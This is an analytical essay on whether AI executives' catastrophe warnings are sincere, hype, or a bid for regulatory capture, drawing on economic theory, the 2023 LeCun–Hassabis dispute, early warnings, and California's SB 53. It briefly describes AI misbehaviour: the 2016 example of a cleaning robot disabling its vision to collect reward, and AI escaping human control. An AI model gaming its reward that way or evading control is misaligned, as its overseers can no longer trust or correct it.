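# How AI executives answer the charge that their risk warnings are hype or regulatory capture

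## What are AI executives accused of, and what would count as an answer?

Leaders of frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models of their time, have warned repeatedly that their own technology could cause catastrophes. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three have said that advanced AI might slip out of human control and have asked governments to regulate it.

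Manufacturers do not usually warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, and critics have two unflattering explanations for why AI executives do. The hype charge is that such warnings advertise how powerful a company's product is and so raise its value. The capture charge is that executives stir up fear to get rules that protect their companies from competitors. People often make both charges together, but the mechanisms differ, and a good answer to one may not answer the other.

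### The hype charge

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, has made the hype charge most bluntly. He wrote in 2024, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. A warning that a model could help someone build a weapon, or outwit the people running it, is also a claim about the model's abilities. Anyone who believes the warning will infer that the model could also do a lot of profitable work. Investors then pay more for a share of the company, and customers worry that their rivals will buy first.

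Ng added that alarming talk is an easy way to get attention, and that it lets a company present itself as a saviour whose product is safe while everyone else's is dangerous. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists further benefits. If governments and firms expect extremely powerful AI, they invest heavily in a race to build it first. And people thinking about extinction give less attention to copyright and surveillance, where the companies face legal trouble now. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, repeated an older jibe about vanity. When Robert Oppenheimer agonised over his part in building the atomic bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann remarked that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin.

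Critics of the industry can also advertise it by accident. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both depends on and adds to the hype around the technology it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to AI, arguing that critics who describe the systems as all-powerful repeat the sales pitch, when many of the systems barely work. Its example is emotion AI, software that purports to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act reflected worries about mass emotional manipulation, and campaigners had to pull attention back to the harm such software was already doing. Vinsel's term describes the effect of what someone says, whoever says it, so finding criti-hype in a speech is not evidence that the speaker was cynical.

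Anthropic's commercial situation makes the charge easy to believe. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*, from 2026, observed that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion ahead of its stock market listing in the same week that Amodei published a policy plan warning of risks to humanity. The timing shows that the company had an opportunity to benefit from the warnings, but not that they raised the valuation, which investors could have based on sales.

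The mechanism also has a weakness, because it works only if listeners conclude "powerful, so I want it" and not "dangerous, so I'll stay away". Regulation could help with that, according to the Washington Examiner column *Four reasons why the OpenAI CEO would lobby for more regulation*, written in the week of Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. The column argued that big companies often seek rules to reassure buyers, as Mattel did with toys and Monsanto did with genetically modified food. On this account, the hype and capture charges are connected, because the warning advertises the product's power and the rule certifies its safety.

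### The capture charge

The second accusation has a longer history. In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He was challenging the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public.

Stigler argued that a politically powerful industry would want rules rather than cash because every new firm entering the industry would claim a share of the cash, whereas a rule can keep new firms out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938, and that the federal deposit insurer's power over new banks had cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 percent. A rule can also limit competition without mentioning it. In the early 1930s, Texas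 and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now associate it with him. Strictly, it means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but in arguments about AI it often means any rule that favours incumbents. The looser sense fits most of this dispute, since in 2023 the United States had no dedicated AI regulator to capture.

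The supposed mechanism in AI depends on fixed costs. Frightened legislators require licences, safety tests and audits. Compliance takes lawyers and security staff, and the cost doesn't fall in proportion to the firm's size. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. Economists use the term "barrier to entry" for a cost that a newcomer must bear before it can compete. An incumbent can gain from such a barrier even while paying its own share.

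Andreessen made this argument on a podcast in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel" in which nobody could enter the AI business without large teams of lawyers and policy staff. The argument remained relevant in July 2026, by which time Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all published proposals for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics similarly say that proposals to slow AI development might keep the current leaders ahead.

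Stigler noticed that regulation can favour small firms, because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Sam Peltzman, an economist in Stigler's tradition, made a different point, which the blog Conversable Economist (2022) summarises: a rule can do the public good and still hurt small firms more. Established drug companies can bear the high cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. A barrier to entry therefore doesn't prove that a rule is pointless, or that its backers wanted the barrier.

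### Bootleggers, Baptists and the people who make the charges

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how a self-interested rule can win public support, and AI critics still borrow his explanation. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had joined a White House economic council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but was surprised to find that the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in abolishing them. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists give a public reason for the law, which lets the bootleggers profit without either group having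 to lie.

Andreessen applied the scheme to AI. His Baptists are true believers in catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation creates a cartel of government-approved AI vendors. He went further than Yandle by arguing that many apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to raise alarm. Andreessen has a stake too, since his venture firm backs the kind of start-ups that would bear the costs of such regulation. But he concedes two points that his allies tend to leave out. The Baptists might be right even if they provide cover for the bootleggers, and their arguments need an answer on the merits because impugning their motives is not enough.

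The scheme doesn't fit AI executives neatly, because one person can fill both roles. A chief executive who would profit from a licensing law may also believe that the world needs one.

The people making these charges disagree about regulation. One group wants fewer rules. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for the free-market site Econlib, criticised Altman's proposal to the Senate for an agency that would license large AI models and require safety tests before release. They read it as a list of hurdles for competitors. Researchers who favour open-source AI agree, as does the White House adviser David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. Another group wants tougher rules, or different ones. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2023 that big technology companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" of existential risk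 to promote their products and strengthen their position (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). The New Republic's writer thinks Anthropic and OpenAI should face stringent regulation, but objects to letting their executives draft it.

This disagreement matters for testing the charges because the two groups expect the companies to behave differently. Econlib's writers expect a frontier company to want heavy licensing. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* describes a company that wants to appear to call for regulation while avoiding rules on the less capable systems it already sells. If OpenAI or Google fights a strict safety bill, that counts against the first theory and is what the second predicts. If Anthropic supports one, that supports the first theory. A critic who treats both events as proof of bad faith is not testing either theory.

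### LeCun, Hassabis, Ng and Hinton in October 2023

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the charges and received the usual reply within one week in the autumn of 2023, just before the British government hosted a summit on AI safety. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who by 2023 were warning that AI might cause human extinction.

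LeCun had already complained that month about regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety. On October 29 the physicist Max Tegmark goaded him on X, writing that the arguments of Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and others could not be refuted with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting a regulatory capture of the industry. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. If the campaign worked, he warned, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI and everything people read and see through it, which he called the real catastrophe. A few days later he wrote that rules for products such as driving assistance were fine, but that he opposed rules on research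 and development, particularly limits on computing power.

Hassabis answered on October 31. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, which carries CNBC's report of the interview, reports that he denied DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture and disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He named misinformation, deepfakes and bias as near-term harms. He also said that bad actors might misuse general-purpose systems, which raised questions about who should have access to them. In the longer term, he said, developers would have to make sure that systems as capable as humans stayed controllable and kept the goals people gave them. He said governments should start on this early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening", and called for international agreement, including dialogue with China.

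Hassabis denied the motive and restated the danger. In CNBC's account, he did not discuss whether his company was lobbying, or for what, which was a fair question because DeepMind was closely informing the British government's approach to AI at the time. He also did not say who would bear the cost of the rules he had in mind, or how they would avoid concentrating AI in a few companies. His remark about proliferation and access came closest to addressing LeCun's worry about open models, but it weakens his case. Anyone who thinks wide access is a danger has a reason to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and LeCun had accused him of wanting to restrict them.

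Meta had interests too. It was one of the largest companies releasing its models openly, and The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that it might hope to make them a standard platform, as Google did with Android on phones, and earn money from services built on top. The same article defended LeCun's good faith by arguing that a scientist of his standing could work anywhere he liked. That may well be right, but the same argument would also defend Hassabis.

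Ng made his accusation in the same week, in an interview with *The Australian Financial Review*. He said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", which lobbyists then used to argue for damaging laws. He did not name anyone, but Hinton replied on X that his own departure from Google in May of that year did not fit this conspiracy theory, because he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat.

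Hinton's retort is better evidence than Hassabis's denial, but for a narrower claim, that a leading expert could believe in the danger with no company to protect. It can't show that Altman, Amodei or Hassabis believed in it, since they had not left their companies. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to lock up AI research to protect their business. In Yandle's terms, this makes Hinton a Baptist, someone whose sincere support for regulation helps the businesses that profit from it.

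LeCun, the most prominent accuser, also softened his account of the executives. VentureBeat reported that he thought some of them were "genuinely worried about existential risk", but wrong, prone to exaggerate, and convinced that only they could handle the technology. He did not think this concession weakened his case against the rules.

### Three questions and a yardstick

The quarrel combines three separate questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the warning is true, and whether the proposed rule favours the speaker. Any combination of answers is possible. LeCun's considered view was that some executives were sincere but mistaken, and that their rules would favour them anyway. An executive could also be cynical about a danger that happens to be real. Peltzman's drug companies show that a sound rule against a real hazard can still favour the firms that back it.

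A motive therefore cannot settle whether a claim is true. If a speaker would have issued a warning whether or not it was true, the warning is no evidence either way, and a listener should set it aside and decide the question on other evidence. The New Republic's article compares AI executives to oil companies. Once governments seemed to take global warming seriously, the article recounts, oil companies began echoing climate scientists' warnings and publishing transition plans, partly to keep control of the rules. The planet was warming even though the companies' motives were suspect. After listing the incentives for spreading fear, Ng similarly wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that he preferred to argue about what a policy would do.

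The executives' replies are still worth testing, because much of the public argument is about whether to trust the executives. A reply is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that a sincere speaker is more likely to be able to give it than an insincere one.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a listener thinks it equally likely, 50 percent each way, that an executive is sincere or insincere. The executive then does something costly. The listener judges that a sincere person would do it with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

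(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55, or about 73 percent.

If the executive merely says "I really mean this", the listener learns nothing, because a sincere person and an insincere one would each say so with probability 0.9. The probability that the executive is sincere is 0.45 ÷ 0.90, which is still 50 percent. A sceptic who began at 20 percent would rise only to 40 percent after the costly act, so two people who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether the executive is sincere.

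A statement is cheap talk if a sincere and an insincere speaker could make it equally easily. An act is a costly signal if an insincere speaker would be less willing to make the sacrifice it requires. Andreessen drew a rougher version of this distinction when he told readers to watch what the people building AI do, not what they say. Hassabis's denial was cheap talk because an executive pursuing regulatory capture would also have denied it, but the denial could still be true. Hinton's resignation was a costly signal, but only of his own sincerity.

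When someone applies the yardstick to a real company, a large sacrifice is not automatically a strong signal. If giving up a contract wins the company admiring headlines and new customers, an insincere executive might do it too, and the 0.3 in the example rises towards 0.8. Statements against interest, meaning those that harm the speaker's own position, raise a similar problem. Listeners usually find them more believable, but the hype charge is that saying "our product is dangerous" does not harm the speaker's position. Nobody can count the warnings as statements against interest before finding out how they affect the business.

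The second is that several signals are not always much stronger evidence than one. Two independent acts with the odds above would move the even-handed listener from 50 percent to about 88 percent. If both acts serve the same marketing plan, the second adds little evidence, and the listener should stay much closer to the 73 percent reached after the first.

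## Did they give the same warnings before there was money in AI?

An executive accused of inventing a fear to sell a product can point to a warning he wrote before the product existed. That is better evidence than a denial, because a warning written in 2011 can't have been meant to answer an accusation made in 2023.

Amodei (2026) gives the clearest recent example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he joined the field in 2014 hoping to speed up medical research, soon concluded that AI would also bring serious risks, and was working on them by 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". He had also cited his history in March 2025, when the interviewer in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission marketing. Amodei began his answer by saying that he and his co-founders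 left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they did not feel its leaders were taking the dangers seriously.

This reply fully answers the charge only if the early statement was a warning like today's and the speaker had little to gain from it. Few of the documents meet both conditions.

### Shane Legg in 2011

Legg founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, but he was interested in very powerful AI before then. He defended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in June 2008, according to a university notice of the same name (USI, 2008). The thesis explored a theoretical model of an optimal artificial intelligence, so the notice is evidence that he was thinking about such AI, but not of whether it frightened him.

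In a questionnaire he answered by email in 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. Asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly, he said that extinction would probably come eventually. He put the chance of it coming within about a year of human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028.

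This is a real warning about extinction, and the closest match to what executives say now. But he was asked about an AI that was badly made, and his range of 5 to 50 percent mostly shows that he didn't know. He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that as awareness grew, companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

Legg did have a company by then, but it had attracted little investment. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* in 2026 that the investor Peter Thiel had put about $2 million into DeepMind for half the shares, and that no other investor was crazy enough to back it. The interviewer introduced Legg by his academic work and did not mention DeepMind, so the interview would have done nothing to promote the company.

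Legg has also been consistent. He co-wrote the 145-page paper on AI safety that Google DeepMind published in April 2025, which warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as a person at most tasks) could cause severe harm. Fortune (2025) noted that his median forecast for AGI was still 2028.

### Sam Altman in 2015

Altman's early statements are worded much more strongly. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He wrote that the machine might wipe people out without malice while pursuing an unrelated goal, much as people kill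 bacteria when they wash their hands. He guessed that such a machine was still somewhat far away, but called it sloppy and dangerous to dismiss the problem for that reason.

In a second post, Altman asked for regulation, so it also bears on the capture charge. He wanted a new American agency to watch for progress towards superhuman AI. Companies would periodically show it what their systems could do, and past a certain point they might have to work on computers cut off from any network. Eight years later he asked the Senate for an agency to license large models. He did not come up with the idea of a regulator to protect ChatGPT, because he first proposed one before ChatGPT existed.

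A suspicious reader could point to parts of the post. Altman hoped regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he wanted the government to give plenty of research money to groups that complied. Within months he was planning an AI project of his own, which he would have counted among the good guys. In a May 25, 2015 email to Musk, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the people building it would get "startup-like compensation".

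A few days later, Altman made his best-known remark on the subject, telling a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies" (Galef, 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). The remark sounds like a joke, but he also said that in President Obama's place he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing some. Altman's blog posts are therefore good evidence that he held this belief before OpenAI existed, though he may have held it for only a few months before planning an AI company.

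### The DeepMind founders' reassurances

Google bought DeepMind at the beginning of 2014 for £400 million. Over the next few years, Hassabis mostly urged calm about AI's risks in public.

Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015), in *General Purpose Learning Machines*, wrote that they had long stood up for the importance of AI safety and ethics. They also complained that some people had become too optimistic about the pace of progress and that doomsday images kept appearing in the media. "As is usually the case, the reality is not so extreme", they wrote. They said the remaining technical problems would take a generation of talented researchers, which would leave time to deal with the safety questions.

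Speaking for himself at about the same time, Hassabis went further, saying that any technology worth worrying about was "many, many decades away", as quoted in TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*. International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* summarised another interview after the sale, in which he said he had rebuked Bill Gates and Musk for their comments on the danger, and that it didn't help when people brilliant in other fields talked about something they knew little about.

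Suleyman was blunter in 2015, when he said that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues", according to Business Insider's *Google*. He described AI as a tool that people would control and limit, as they do washing machines and tractors.

By January 2023 Hassabis sounded different. Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* (2023) reported that he thought AI was "on the cusp" of making tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and that he urged competitors to be more careful. He may have changed his tone because the field was moving faster than he expected, which would be reasonable for someone who had thought the danger was decades off. He may also have had a commercial motive. OpenAI had embarrassed his company by releasing ChatGPT a few weeks earlier, and when Mallaby visited him around then, Hassabis told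 him "this is war". His company stood to benefit if its competitors slowed down.

The dates don't show which explanation is right, because a Google subsidiary probably benefited from reassuring the public in 2015 and from urging caution in 2023. They do show that Hassabis had not publicly given the same warning all along. His 2015 remarks are also some evidence against the hype charge, because DeepMind's founders passed up the publicity that talk of doom could have brought them when newspapers were already full of it. But they had less reason to want publicity, since they had already sold the company.

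Suleyman changed less than Hassabis did. In September 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI, before moving to Microsoft, he argued for "containment" and for government licensing of powerful systems. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) described this as a mission to ensure humanity's survival. The same month, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’* (Confino, 2023) reported that he dismissed the threat in those words and preferred to discuss "101 more practical issues". A person can want strict controls on a technology without thinking it useful to talk about extinction. Still, the criticism that all AI executives tell the same story about doom does not fit Suleyman.

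### Dario Amodei and the cleaning robot

Amodei's 2026 essay links to a technical paper from June 2016, when he was a researcher at Google Brain. The paper is the weakest warning among these documents.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, studied accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by faults in a system's design or training. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because going around would take longer, or try out a new mopping technique on an electrical outlet. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision. They also asked how designers could supervise a robot when checking every action would be impractical, and how a robot trained in offices would behave on a factory floor.

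"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said AI would probably be "overwhelmingly beneficial for humanity". It mentioned the public discussion of superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, but set it aside because such extreme scenarios could lead to speculation that lacked precision. It did say that the problems it described would probably matter more as AI gained autonomy and took over more important jobs. But it didn't mention that one of its lead authors feared a catastrophe.

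Amodei may well have feared a catastrophe in 2016. Researchers choose a framing that their colleagues will take seriously, and at the time a cleaning robot was a safer example than the end of the world. The paper supports the literal claim in Amodei's essay, that he was working to understand and address AI's risks, but not the stronger claim that he was predicting catastrophe then.

Better evidence comes from the end of Altman's second blog post, in early 2015, where he thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario". Amodei had therefore read an argument about extinction and regulation more than a year before the paper came out, though the acknowledgement doesn't show what he thought of it.

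| Speaker | Date | What he said, in substance | Commercial position then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011 | AI is the top risk of the century; if it is badly built, the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI is perhaps 5 percent, perhaps 50 | Co-founder of DeepMind, a small start-up with no product |
| Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and its sequel | Early 2015 | Superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence; governments should regulate it | Head of Y Combinator; no AI laboratory |
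| Altman, as Galef reported | June 2015 | AI will probably end the world, with great companies in the meantime | Same post; investor in a company doing AI safety research; had proposed a new laboratory to Musk |
| Hassabis and colleagues | 2015 | Safety matters, but doomsday images exaggerate and human-level AI is not close | Senior staff at Google, which had bought their company |
| Hassabis, as TweakTown quoted him | About 2015 | Any AI worth worrying about is many decades away | Same |
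| Suleyman, as Business Insider quoted him | 2015 | Existential risk is a distraction from nearer ethical problems | Same |
| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | AI systems may cause accidents, and five research problems need work; extreme scenarios are set aside | Researcher at Google Brain |

### What an early record rules out

Suppose an executive warns of catastrophe today, and a listener starts by giving each of three explanations a probability of one third. The executive may have invented the fear to sell current products. He may have held it for years and be speaking up only because he believes it. Or he may have held it for years but now choose when and how loudly to warn with the business in mind.

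Now suppose somebody finds a strong warning from before the executive had a product. Using invented numbers again, assume a 0.5 probability that someone who really held the fear would have left such a document, since many worried people never write anything down, and a 0.05 probability that someone who invented the fear later would have left one. The ratio of the three accounts is then 0.05 to 0.5 to 0.5, and dividing each by the total of 1.05 gives about 5 percent for the invented fear and about 48 percent for each of the others.

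The old blog post nearly rules out the first account, that the warnings are an act, but it doesn't help decide between the other two, since it would be equally likely under either. The reply is therefore less effective against the better critics, whose arguments don't depend on the warnings being insincere. LeCun had already granted that some of the executives were genuinely worried, and Ng complained that entrepreneurs used the danger to interest investors, which they could do while believing in it.

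The strength of the argument from early warnings also depends on the executive. The calculation works roughly as described for Altman. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei co-wrote, is much weaker evidence, because a researcher with no fear of catastrophe could have written it. Hassabis's public remarks from 2015 would shift the result in the opposite direction.

"Before there was money" is also a hard condition to apply, because people found companies on the money they expect. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019, when models could barely produce a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years they would bring in billions of dollars. In 2015, Altman was already expecting great companies. These men had no AI revenue when they first worried, but they thought the technology would be enormously valuable, and for the same reason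 they thought it dangerous.

The hype charge is persuasive because it is odd for a manufacturer to warn people about his own product. But in 2010 hardly anyone expected AI to amount to much, and the few who did were unusually likely both to fear it and to want to build it. An industry founded by such people would have chief executives who talk about catastrophe even if the talk had no marketing value.

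### What the fear did for the companies

Early warnings brought benefits of their own, however. They helped people find investors, recruits and donors, years before there were any customers.

The evidence on DeepMind is mixed. Hassabis met Thiel in 2010 at the Singularity Conference, a gathering of AI enthusiasts that Mallaby places on the borderline between visionary and weirdo. Altman partly credits DeepMind's funding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had spent years arguing that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In a February 2023 post reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" when the idea of AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". So the community that worried about AI seems to have helped DeepMind get its start, but this doesn't show that Thiel invested because of those worries.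 *Book review*, a 2026 discussion of Mallaby's biography, says the investment appealed to him partly because it was contrarian, and that he gave up on investing further by late 2012, when it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The pitch that Hassabis remembers, as McDowell (2026) reports it, was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, with no mention of doom.

One story does show a warning attracting a buyer. Musk, who had begun warning the public about AI by 2014, once told Hassabis that people could escape to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that his AI could build its own rocket and follow them. As Mallaby tells it, Musk said after a long silence that he wanted to do AI too. He later tried to buy DeepMind.

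OpenAI gained more from the fear, although much of it was fear of a particular owner controlling AI. In emails quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". On Mallaby's reading of the emails, the other founders won over Sutskever, who had been a star researcher at Google, partly by presenting themselves as the small, virtuous alternative. This mattered because DeepMind, as Altman told his colleagues, was preparing "massive counteroffers" to the first recruits. OpenAI also attracted donors, and says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others as a nonprofit (OpenAI, 2024).

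OpenAI's nonprofit structure helped make its virtuous pitch believable, but the founders were reconsidering that structure in less than two years. In September 2017, Musk registered a for-profit company as a proposed new form for the laboratory. OpenAI pointed this out to discredit him when he later sued, but the early date also reflects badly on its own founders.

The best evidence that a reputation for taking the danger of AI seriously helps Anthropic hire comes from Amodei himself. His 2026 essay says the company has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then tend to take an interest in the same practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press. He uses this to argue that market pressure can spread good behaviour, and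 it may well do so.

These benefits weaken the earlier calculation a little. If talking about risk already attracted talent and donations in 2015, an insincere founder had some reason to do it then, and the figure of 0.05 is too low. Raising it to 0.2 would increase the probability that the fear was invented from about 5 percent to about 17 percent. Legg's 2011 answers are harder to explain this way, because he gave them as a researcher and asked for nothing.

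The founders' own reasoning is a bigger problem for the reply than any of this. Altman wrote in an email to Musk that humanity almost certainly can't be stopped from developing AI, and within three sentences he was hoping that "someone other than Google" would do it first. He then co-founded OpenAI to build it. Five years later Amodei and his colleagues decided that OpenAI was not careful enough and started Anthropic. Each founder may have believed every step of his reasoning, but an ambitious person would be glad to conclude that AI's danger is a reason to build it himself. Each new laboratory also gave the others another competitor to worry about. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that his plan to pull the industry towards safer habits works better if Anthropic is in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

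## Do the rules they support really spare smaller companies?

An executive who has feared AI for fifteen years can still back a law that happens to protect his company, so executives have to answer the charge of regulatory capture separately. They usually say that the rules they support bind companies like theirs and exempt small ones. Outsiders can check this more easily than anyone's sincerity, because legislators have to write down which companies a law covers.

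### Altman's promise to the Senate

Altman made this promise on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He proposed requiring companies to get licences and pass tests before releasing AI models, and creating a new US regulatory agency, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* noted that his written statement limited the licences to the "most powerful models". GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

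Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down smaller startups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023), because a small model could still do great harm. He also raised the fixed-cost problem himself, saying it would be a mistake to impose burdens that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company couldn't.

Two days later Altman wrote on X that regulation should apply only to models above a capability threshold and that regulatory capture was bad. In Delhi that June he said OpenAI had asked for regulation only of itself and bigger companies. By then Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also backed licences for the most capable models. Altman has since said that regulation which reduces competition is "a very bad thing".

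None of this included a number, which made the promise hard to test. A capability threshold also exempts a small company only while its models are weak, so a challenger would need the regulator's permission at about the time it became a serious competitor. That could be the right point for a safety rule, but it's also where an incumbent would want a barrier.

### The dispute of October 2025

By 2025 Anthropic had become the main target of the charge of regulatory capture, largely because it was supporting bills. One of them, California's SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29.

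Two weeks later Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He recalled being afraid, as a child, of shapes in the dark that turned out to be furniture when he switched on the light. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He described himself as optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid of it, and he wanted the public to press AI companies to be more open.

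David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing. His essay had mostly been about how strange the technology was, and hardly about which companies should follow which rules, but Sacks thought it was using fear to bring about state laws.

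Amodei (2025) replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and wrote that Anthropic had supported this exemption to protect startups and "in fact proposed an early version of it". He added that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sold to tens of thousands of them.

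The claim about the exemption is fair. Anthropic can take credit for the idea of a revenue cutoff, though the bill's opponents had a good deal to do with raising the figure. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal for transparency rules suggested a cutoff of about $100 million, and SB 53 also used $100 million at one stage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, lists the increase to $500 million among changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

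I think the argument about customers is weaker than it looks.

The startups that buy Claude build products on it, but the capture charge is about startups that might train a rival model. A supplier does best with many customers and few competitors, so Anthropic could depend on its startup customers and still gain from obstacles to startups that would compete with it.

### Amodei's reply to Gavin Baker

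The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

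In a post on X, Amodei argued that regulating AI doesn't have to concentrate it. Fair institutions can spread power, he wrote, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does, even if they can feel stuffy and elitist. He said Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". He cited SB 53 and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. He also cited testing plans that would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones, and Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, which would restrain only the leading companies.

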